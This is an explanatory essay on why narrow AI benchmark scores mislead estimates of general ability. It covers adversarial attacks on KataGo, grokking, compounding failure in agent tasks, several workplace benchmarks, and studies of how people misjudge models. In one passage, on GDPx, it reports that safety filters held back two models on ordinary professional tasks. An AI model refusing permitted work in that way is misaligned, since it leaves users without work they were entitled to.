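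In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs and trained a new opponent against each repaired program. The table shows how often the new opponent won when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added ring positions to its practice games (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training the program and its attacker in turn | 42% |
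| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

All three of these opponents still used rings, with variations that people find easy to handle. The repairs did help somewhat. In the nine-round experiment, the program soon won more than 95% of its games against whichever attacker it had just practised on, and a separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But the program learned to stop particular versions of the trick without learning to recognise rings in general. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the problem lies in self-play, where a program meets only opponents that play as it does and training may never lead it to explore such positions.

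These win rates measure how often KataGo loses to opponents that seek out its weak spot, not how often it fails in normal play. A program that loses to these opponents most of the time can still beat practically every human who plays ordinary Go. The weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a strong practice partner, but it would matter in a tournament with prize money, where opponents have a reason to look for it.

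### When more training leads to the rule

A network can also learn the general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) showed this on small data sets generated by a fixed rule. A simple example of such a data set is a table of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2, with some of the entries hidden. A network can memorise the visible entries while scoring no better than chance on the hidden ones. In some of the experiments, the score on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect well after the network had memorised the training examples. Smaller data sets needed more training before this happened. A researcher who stopped when the training score reached 100% would have wrongly concluded that the network could only memorise.

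Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay in grokking to the size of the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A network can fit the training examples with weights of many sizes, but only a narrower range gives good results on new examples. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorise quickly but take much longer to reach that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on rule-generated data. The delay therefore depends on how the network is trained and is not inevitable.

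The taxi models show a milder version. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training and found that it learned legal turns and a sense of direction before it could reliably tell intersections apart. It handled detours better as it learned to distinguish intersections. In the theory-of-mind study, by contrast, ten passes through the training data did not improve performance on unfamiliar benchmarks. Grokking can take far longer than that, so more training might still have helped, but the results gave no sign that it would.

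Even a perfect score after grokking shows only that the network can fill in the entries of the same table that were hidden during training. It would take another test to find out whether the network could handle larger numbers or a differently worded sum.

### Does this apply to frontier models?

The taxi and orbit models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned from a single kind of sequence. A frontier model's training data includes physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan, and the model can often write a program or consult a map. The small models' failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a frontier model would fail at the same tasks. But they do show that a model can score almost perfectly without having learned the rule, and KataGo shows that the same is true of a model that is much better than people on average.

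There is little direct evidence on large language models, and it is fairly old. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave several language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score, which measures how consistently it treats such sets alike, was only 0.21.

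The orbit study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. For each of five simulated solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of an unnamed "outcome", which was the force. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. The test didn't include any people, so it is unclear how many physicists would have guessed what the numbers were. The models also had to write out all 450 predictions for each system, and the length of the list may have caused some of the errors.

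## What happens when single tasks are joined into whole jobs?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a request by taking actions, such as opening files or searching the web, and looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. The software around the model that lets it take these actions is called a harness. Most jobs people want to give an agent consist of many small tasks, and the agent may do each of these well in isolation. The simplest way to estimate its chance of finishing the whole job is to multiply its chances of success on each task.

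### The compounding argument

If a job has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 37% of 100-step jobs, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes about 90%. A 100-item test of single steps could easily miss this difference, because the weaker agent has a 37% chance of a perfect score.

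The formula often underestimates how many jobs an agent will finish, because agents can notice and repair their errors. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right at first and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. Its failure rate per step is then 0.1%, and it finishes about 90% of 100-step jobs. A coding agent can find and fix mistakes by running its program and reading the error message. But an agent can't take back an email it has sent, and it won't repair a mistake it doesn't notice. Similarly, among the taxi models, only the random-walk model usually recovered from a detour.

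Failures are also rarely independent. Suppose one customer in a hundred sends files the agent can't open, so every step of that customer's job fails, while every step of every other job succeeds. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but 99% of the jobs succeed instead of the 37% expected if failures were independent.

If p comes from tests of isolated steps, pⁿ can instead be too optimistic. Joining tasks adds work that none of them contains, such as remembering which night the train arrives when booking the hotel. An agent may also do a step less well after hours of other work than at the start.

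OpenAI's records of its own research work allow a rough check on whether failures compound in longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and an estimated 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each longer task were two shorter ones in a row, the expected success rate would be 0.46², or 21%. In March 2026, agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, when the same calculation predicts 5%. Agents beat the prediction both times, but some of the longer tasks may be of easier kinds, so the comparison can't show how much repairing errors helped them. Success varied a lot by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software that serves models to users.

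### A hundred everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks in cluttered workspaces. It covered 12 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level. One model didn't run in one harness, leaving 53,100 runs. The median request is only 43 words long, but the median workspace holds 188 files, including emails, receipts, chat logs and old versions of documents. For 90 of the tasks, another AI model judges the result against a list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The other ten use automated code tests.

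In one task, an agent has to find a restaurant where four friends can have dinner that night. A saved web page shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email confirms a private event there. Baan Thai has two branches, and the available table is at the more distant one. The agent also has to allow for allergies, travel time and the group's usual spending, and to name the files that established the budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 passed. In 331 of the failures, the only fault was that the agent didn't name the required files.

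The criterion is fair, because the request asked for those files. But a missing file name gets the same grade as a dinner at a closed restaurant, which is a much bigger problem. When Koc and colleagues rescored the attempts without the criteria on naming sources and on stale information, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, saw its score rise from 62.5% to 74.7%.

Omissions were common in other tasks too. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that they accounted for 51% of failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. Such an agent might pass separate tests of finding a fact and writing a note, but leave the fact out of the note when it has to do both.

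### Three attempts at the same task

Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks, and all three on 48.8%. These figures are averages over harnesses and effort levels, and the three attempts were always made under the same conditions. The 75.1% and 48.8% come from the same sets of three attempts, although Rubio-Licht describes them as 75% accuracy in one test, falling to 49% on repetition.

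If every task were equally hard for Astra, each attempt would have a 62.5% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass in three attempts would be 1 − 0.375³, or about 95%, and the chance of passing all three would be 0.625³, or about 24%.

| Result of three attempts | Reported | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| One or two pass | 26.3% | 70.3% |
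| None passes | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra therefore nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed others. Based on the reported figures, another attempt at the same task had an 86% chance of passing after a pass, but only 23% after a failure. Differences between harnesses and effort levels can't explain much of this, because Astra's average stayed between 54% and 67% across all of them.

For someone who uses an agent every day, this is better than random failures, because they can learn which jobs not to give it. Trying again is less useful than the 62.5% suggests, and it helps only if somebody can tell which attempt was right. For the dinner task, that means checking the emails and the calendar.

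Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, acknowledges that some of the mixed results may come from the judge rather than the agent. When the researchers had the judge grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the 12 models tested. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of 278 decisions about single criteria. The humans confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so about a fifth of the sampled fails were probably wrong.

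The judge's errors also compound. A typical task has about eight criteria, and a good submission fails if the judge wrongly fails it on just one. The judge also makes the opposite error, and 6% of its passes were wrong. If these errors were independent, only 0.94⁸, or 61%, of the submissions it passed on eight criteria would really meet them all. The true share is probably higher, because wrong passes are likely to cluster in doubtful submissions. But no people graded whole submissions, so the accuracy of the 62.5% figure is unknown.

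### How much the harness matters

Koc and colleagues found that the choice of model accounts for 95.7% of the variation in average scores and the choice of harness for 0.36%. These shares depend heavily on which models are compared. The weakest model passed 18.8% of attempts, which made the differences between models large. Among the five best models, the model accounts for 65.6% and the harness for 16.5%.

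An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and changing the harness can shift a model's score by more than the gap between it and its rivals. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in the harness Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code, while the averages of the three leading models were only 1.1 points apart. Astra was 4.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and 7.6 behind it in another. *UniClawBench* (2026), another test of agents on real-world tasks, found that the choice of framework mattered more than the choice of model. The same model also scored very differently in two harnesses on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

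The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the study, makes one of the five harnesses. Its harness came first on average, but only by a hundredth of a point, and it fell to fourth after the rescoring.

### Supplying the context or making the agent find it

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (September 2025) introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks, and other experts compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance, and that models did best when the brief, the data and the requirements were all provided.

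Finding out what a client wants and which spreadsheet is current can be a large part of a job, so a task that supplies this information is narrower than the job itself. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on GDPval and two similar tests to go together with real usefulness, but they judged the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could take over whole professions.

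SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, published GDPx in November 2026 partly in response to this. It covers 11 fields, with a default limit of eight hours per task. Under30CEO describes one finance task in which a private equity fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search about 2,000 files for the facts it needs.

Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini scored above zero in finance. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus and Astra, which partly explains the low scores. Astra ranks first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the filters intervened, are excluded.

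The gap between the 12% on GDPx and the near-human results on GDPval can't be attributed to the missing context alone, because the tasks, the length of the work, the models and the grading also differed. GDPval's experts chose which of two pieces of work they preferred, so a model could win with a flawed report if the human's was worse. The GDPx score is the share of tasks that an agent passes.

Comparing two tests from the company Mercor raises some of the same problems. TechInformed reports a top score of 67% on Mercor's APEX benchmark, where models have no tools. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), where agents work with files and applications, the best model scored 24.0%. Both results date from around the start of 2026, so they are closer in time than the GDPval and GDPx results, but they also come from different sets of tasks.

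### Why other scores are so much higher

In the same month as GDPx and ShellBench, two other tests of realistic work produced much higher scores.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tests agents on 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, maps, scans and charts. An agent gets about seven files per task on average and usually has to produce a finished document. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 71.9% and GPT-6 Astra 69.3%.

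These percentages include partial credit. Each task has about 71 criteria, and the score is the share that the agent meets, weighted by importance. Singh and colleagues decided against reporting how many tasks met every criterion, because one missed detail or one error by the automated judge would fail the whole task. That is sensible, since an agent that met each criterion with 99% probability, independently, would meet all 71 only 49% of the time. But a client who receives a document that scores 73% doesn't know which parts need fixing.

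Many of the criteria are also easy for current models. When the researchers left out the criteria that four other models consistently met, the scores fell to between 50% and 57%. Every model scored above 95% on the easy criteria alone.

The highest scores are on LifeVal, OpenAI's benchmark of everyday tasks. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80%, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). About 100 users wrote the tasks, the personal background given to the model and the success criteria. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 98% on organising volunteers before a flood. Such scores on single tasks suggest partial credit or an average over many attempts.

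According to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, OpenAI had used LifeVal for a year to track and improve its models, and had not published the full set of tasks or the scoring code. Much of the improvement may be real, since the company was trying to make its models better at such errands. But no outsider can check whether the 80% carries over to errands that OpenAI hadn't been working on.

The table compares two models that appear in most of these tests. The GDPval figure comes from Singh and colleagues, who scored GDPval's public tasks against criteria instead of using expert preferences.

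| Test | What the agent gets | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | The files it needs | Weighted share of criteria | – | 88.1% |
| LifeVal | Personal background, websites | Not fully published | 80% | – |
| MKA | About 7 files | Weighted share of criteria | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| ShellBench | About 188 files, some outdated | Attempts that meet every criterion | 62.5% | 58.7% |
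| GDPx | Up to thousands of files | Tasks passed | 9.6% | 10.9% |

As the agent has more to search through, scores fall and the scoring gets stricter in almost the same order. The drop fits the idea that finding the context is the hard part, but stricter scoring alone can also lower scores sharply. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, has 100 questions about professional documents and gives the model the document. Surge AI reports that GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of the questions. Both figures come from the same answers, so difficulty and missing context can't explain the 52-point gap.

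*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) applied the strict rule to 70 spreadsheet requests and supplied the complete file each time. The best model passed 38.3% of attempts, well below the best score on ShellBench, where the agent has to search. So an agent with all the information it needs can still do badly on a strict test.

### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It runs agents on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to their success rates. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A horizon of one hour doesn't mean the agent works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

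Few people would hand over work to an assistant who fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In its first study, published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

Compounding predicts something similar. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

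P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives t = h × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. For a horizon of one hour, that is 19 minutes, not far from the measured 15. For a success rate of 99%, t is only 0.0145h, or 52 seconds.

Horizons have become much longer since then. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. On the same assumption, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about five hours at an 80% success rate and 14 minutes at 99%. These figures only illustrate the assumption, which ShellBench gives reason to doubt. If failures are concentrated in particular kinds of task, an agent that succeeds on 80% of five-hour tasks may succeed almost every time on most kinds and fail almost every time on the rest.

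### Code that passes the tests

METR usually uses automated tests to decide whether an agent has succeeded at a software task. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, takes reported problems from open-source projects and runs each project's own tests on the agent's solution. The project's maintainers require more than passing tests, and may reject working code that is hard to read, duplicates something the project already has, or causes trouble elsewhere.

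In March 2026, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* that maintainers would reject many proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) that pass the benchmark's automated test. The code is the same in both cases, so a rejection means that the test covered only part of what a maintainer wants, not that the agent faced a harder problem.

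Maintainers also reject code written by people, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often they would reject human solutions that pass the same tests. Human contributors would normally revise their code in response to the maintainer's comments. Agents could do the same, and a rejected first version may need only small changes. But a company that treats code as finished once it passes the tests will underestimate how much checking its staff still have to do.

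### Harder, or only broader?

Whole jobs are often harder as well as broader, so a low score may only reflect the difficulty. Some benchmarks are difficult on purpose. *GDP.pdf* admitted a question only after at least two leading models had failed it. ShellBench's reviewers also considered difficulty, after seeing attempts by two of the models they later tested. Scores on such benchmarks don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary work.

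Comparing GDPval with GDPx doesn't separate difficulty from breadth. Singh and colleagues came closer by testing Gemini 4 Carbon on GDPval and MKA with the same harness and automated judge. The model scored 88.1% on GDPval and 71.9% on MKA. The difference therefore comes from the tasks and their criteria, but it could still reflect difficulty rather than breadth.

The best-controlled experiment kept the tasks fixed and removed the agent's image-viewing tool. The score stayed the same on GDPval and fell by 4.6 points on MKA. The agent partly compensated by writing programs that turned drawings into patterns of text characters, which worked for some clean diagrams but not for photographs and medical scans. So even a high GDPval score is almost no evidence that an agent can read images.

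The same method would work for clutter. A tester could run the dinner task once with all 180 files and once with only the few that matter, keeping the request and criteria the same. The difference in results would be the effect of having to search. People should do both versions too, since they also overlook emails. ShellBench has no human scores, so nobody knows how many people would pass the dinner task, or how many would forget to name the files.

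A tester can measure how much joining tasks hurts performance by scoring the parts of a job separately and then scoring the whole job. In an invented example, an agent finds the current price list 95% of the time, calculates a quote correctly 90% of the time and writes a suitable email 95% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected success rate of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, for the whole job. If the agent completes 80% of such jobs, its scores on the parts were a good guide. If it completes 60%, something goes wrong between the parts, perhaps because it finds the right price and then quotes an old one.

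When jobs differ in difficulty, the tester should multiply the success rates within each job before averaging over the jobs. An agent that always succeeds with half of the customers and always fails with the rest completes 50% of the jobs. Its average on each part is also 50%, so multiplying the averages for a three-part job would wrongly give 12.5%.

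## Why do people read general ability into narrow success?

Before giving an agent a job, a user has to predict whether it will succeed, usually from a few things they have seen it do. People often make such predictions about each other and are fairly good at it.

One reason is that human abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, which is not unusual for related skills, and scores follow a bell curve. People who score two standard deviations above the mean on one test will average one above the mean on the other, and 88% of them will beat the mean on that second test. A single good result is therefore useful evidence of a person's other abilities.

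In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the roboticist Brooks (2015) distinguished a machine's performance at a task from the competence we would expect of a person who performed equally well. We judge people's wider competence from how they do one task, and we are mistaken when we extend this habit to machines. A 2017 essay by Brooks gives everyday examples of how we judge people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, we might also ask them how to pay on the bus. If a shop assistant sends us to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, we ask somebody else where the bathroom fixtures are.

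### Early warnings

By 2015, chess programs on ordinary laptops had higher ratings than any human had ever achieved. But they couldn't explain in general terms why one move was better than another, as a human player can, and they could teach only by serving as practice opponents. Similarly, the image-labelling systems of 2017 could often caption a photograph of people playing Frisbee as a person would, but they couldn't answer questions. A person who gives that caption can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could play.

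Many current models can both caption the photograph and answer the questions. This is because developers trained them much more broadly, so Brooks was still right about the labelling systems of the time.

People make a related mistake about AI research as a whole. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes the "first-step fallacy", a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has been moving along a single line towards general intelligence since it began, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

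It is harder to tell in advance which AI results are dead ends than to see that climbing a tree won't get you to the moon. Mitchell lists three systems that people described as steps towards more general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's method did not lead to a general system. GPT-3's successors can write programs, read images and operate a computer, so calling it a step towards something more general now looks reasonable. That doesn't mean GPT-3 had those abilities in 2020.

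The names researchers choose can make both mistakes easier. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone. Mitchell applies McDermott's term for such names, "wishful mnemonics", to benchmarks as well. When a model beats the human score on a test with "reading comprehension" in its title, a newspaper can easily report that computers read better than people, even though the score covers only that test's passages and questions.

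### A better model that does worse in use

The formula for expected performance, S(f, p), treats the input distribution p as fixed. But people choose what to ask a general-purpose model, and their choice depends on what they think it can do. Keyon Vafa, who also led the taxi study, worked out the consequences with two colleagues. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, define a model's human-deployed performance as

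H(f) = Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

As before, t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The new term, h(x | f), is question x's share of the questions people give to model f. Improving a model can therefore change H both by making more of its answers correct and by changing which questions people give it.

Their example has two models. An arithmetic model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A calculus model answers the same arithmetic questions and also multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The arithmetic model never does better than the calculus model. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a user has 100 questions of each kind, tries each model on a few, and concludes that the arithmetic model can do only arithmetic while the calculus model can do all three kinds.

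| | Arithmetic model | Calculus model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Human-deployed performance | 100% | 67% |

The calculus model is worse in that a larger share of its answers are wrong. Whether it is less useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful, and if it does more harm, the arithmetic model is more useful. A user who knew about the gap could get 200 right answers from the calculus model and no wrong ones.

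Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of this kind, as long as the better model gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. The proof assumes that people ask the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it answers correctly, so it doesn't show that real users cause reversals. To find out whether they do, the researchers needed to know how people form their expectations.

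### What people conclude from one answer

They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and showed each of them 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two public benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For each pair, the person first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. The person then saw how the model had responded to the other question and could revise the estimate.

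In a pilot with random pairs, most estimates didn't change. People can infer little about arithmetic ability, for example, from a correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more pairs of that kind in the next. They collected 18,972 examples, consisting of 18,480 individual judgments and 492 pairs reserved for testing, each of which was judged by at least eight people.

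BERT predicted whether people would change their estimates on the test pairs with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly. People's conclusions therefore follow fairly regular patterns. For example, wrong answers influence them more than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a changed estimate averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One participant explained a change by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

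That participant was judging difficulty by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found the same habit in laboratory experiments. People treated an AI system's failures on tasks that are easy for humans, and its successes on tasks that are hard for humans, as strong evidence of its overall ability. Someone who sees a model solve an olympiad problem may therefore trust it to count mugs, which is the narrow-task illusion. Someone who sees it miscount mugs may make the opposite error and stop using it for mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found that such beliefs can lead to poor decisions about whether to adopt AI.

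### Do larger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight language models. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's confidence that the model will be correct, the score for one question is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

This rewards confidence when the model is right and doubt when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much doubt about wrong answers counts. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), so α = 1 gives a threshold of 50% and α = 99 gives 99%. The researchers averaged over 500 sampled pairs and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. Four of the eight models are enough to show the pattern.

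| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people trust them too much.

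The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so it is close to people's average doubt about those questions. The figures imply average confidence of about 62% in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in Alpaca's. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The confidence levels are also BERT's estimates of what people would have said, and nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model.

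The measure itself also favours weak models when α is large. Someone who knows only that a model gets 80% of questions right will reasonably be 80% confident about each one, including those it fails. This gives a score of 0.22 at the 99% threshold. The same reasoning about a model that gets 40% right gives 0.60. The stronger model scores far worse even though the person's confidence matches the model's success rate in both cases.

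A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers repeated the survey with school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles, and told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, without saying which. Participants' confidence was a good guide to whether a person would get the next question right, but a much less clear guide to whether a language model would. Llama-2 (70B), for instance, worked out which position Claire was playing at the end of a football match after several swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about Alice. A person who can follow the swaps for one player can normally follow them for the other.

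This experiment covered only two subject areas, and 15 people supplied the human answers. All eight language models in the main comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so it is unclear whether people misjudge current models as much. Repeating the study would require new surveys as well as new models, because people who use chatbots every day may have learned to expect different mistakes.

### Consultants with GPT-4

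In a better-known experiment from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group realistic work tasks, with GPT-4 available to only some of them. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, introduced the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't, even when the tasks seem about equally hard to people.

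On the eighteen tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. On one task outside the frontier, a business problem that required combining figures with interview notes, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory study of people's beliefs about AI, cites the experiment as evidence that GPT-4 can harm professionals' work on tasks outside the frontier.

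The 19 points don't measure how often this happens, because the researchers chose that task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They also decided who had access to GPT-4 and didn't measure what the consultants believed about it, so the experiment doesn't directly test the narrow-task illusion. It does show that professional experience didn't reliably protect people from a plausible wrong answer in their own field. The consultants could solve the problem, since those without GPT-4 did better.

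### Putting a number on jaggedness

Jaggedness is unevenness of a model's abilities compared with the pattern found in people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure it. For each task i, the tester compares the model's score xᵢ with the average μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of a group of people:

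zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A z of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations better than the average person in the group. Any value beyond a limit such as 3 or −3 is clipped to that limit, because otherwise one extreme result, such as superhuman arithmetic, could dominate everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. If a model is equally far above or below people on every task, J is zero. A low J therefore means only that a model is about equally good, or equally bad, at everything tested.

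The paper gives an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
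| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average z is 0.485, and each value is 1.505 away from it, so J is about 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, J is 0.91. The newer model appears smoother, mainly because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z values, and a third task could change it a lot. A z of 0.5 on that task would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's J to 1.23, and a z of −3 would raise it to 2.05. Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method and don't endorse these two benchmarks.

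J also depends on whom the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from contestants who qualified for a selective competition, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more general group. Most adults would get very few AIME questions right, so compared with them, both models would probably reach the z limit of 3 on AIME, and J would be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The tests' maximum scores also affect J. A model that answered every question correctly would have a z of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a J of 0.47 even though the model has no weakness on either test.

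Users most need to know where a model's weak spots are, and they can't learn that from even a reliable J. Two models can have the same J while one is bad at tasks that everyone expects to be hard for a computer and the other, like the calculus model, fails somewhere nobody would think to check. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing measured jaggedness with what users perceive. A large difference could mean that users have the wrong expectations, that they don't know how to prompt the model, or that the benchmarks don't resemble their work.

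### People are uneven too

Coey (2026) notes in *On Jaggedness* that people are jagged relative to each other. A surgeon may be a terrible cook, for example, so unevenness is not peculiar to machines. The index, J, allows a rough comparison between people and models. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5 in the population, a person's J on two tests will average about 0.4. Around 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro in the example (J = 0.91), but only about one in 400 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro (J = 1.50). Given the problems with the baselines, these figures show only that Gemini 3 Pro's score would be fairly ordinary in a person and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be unusual.

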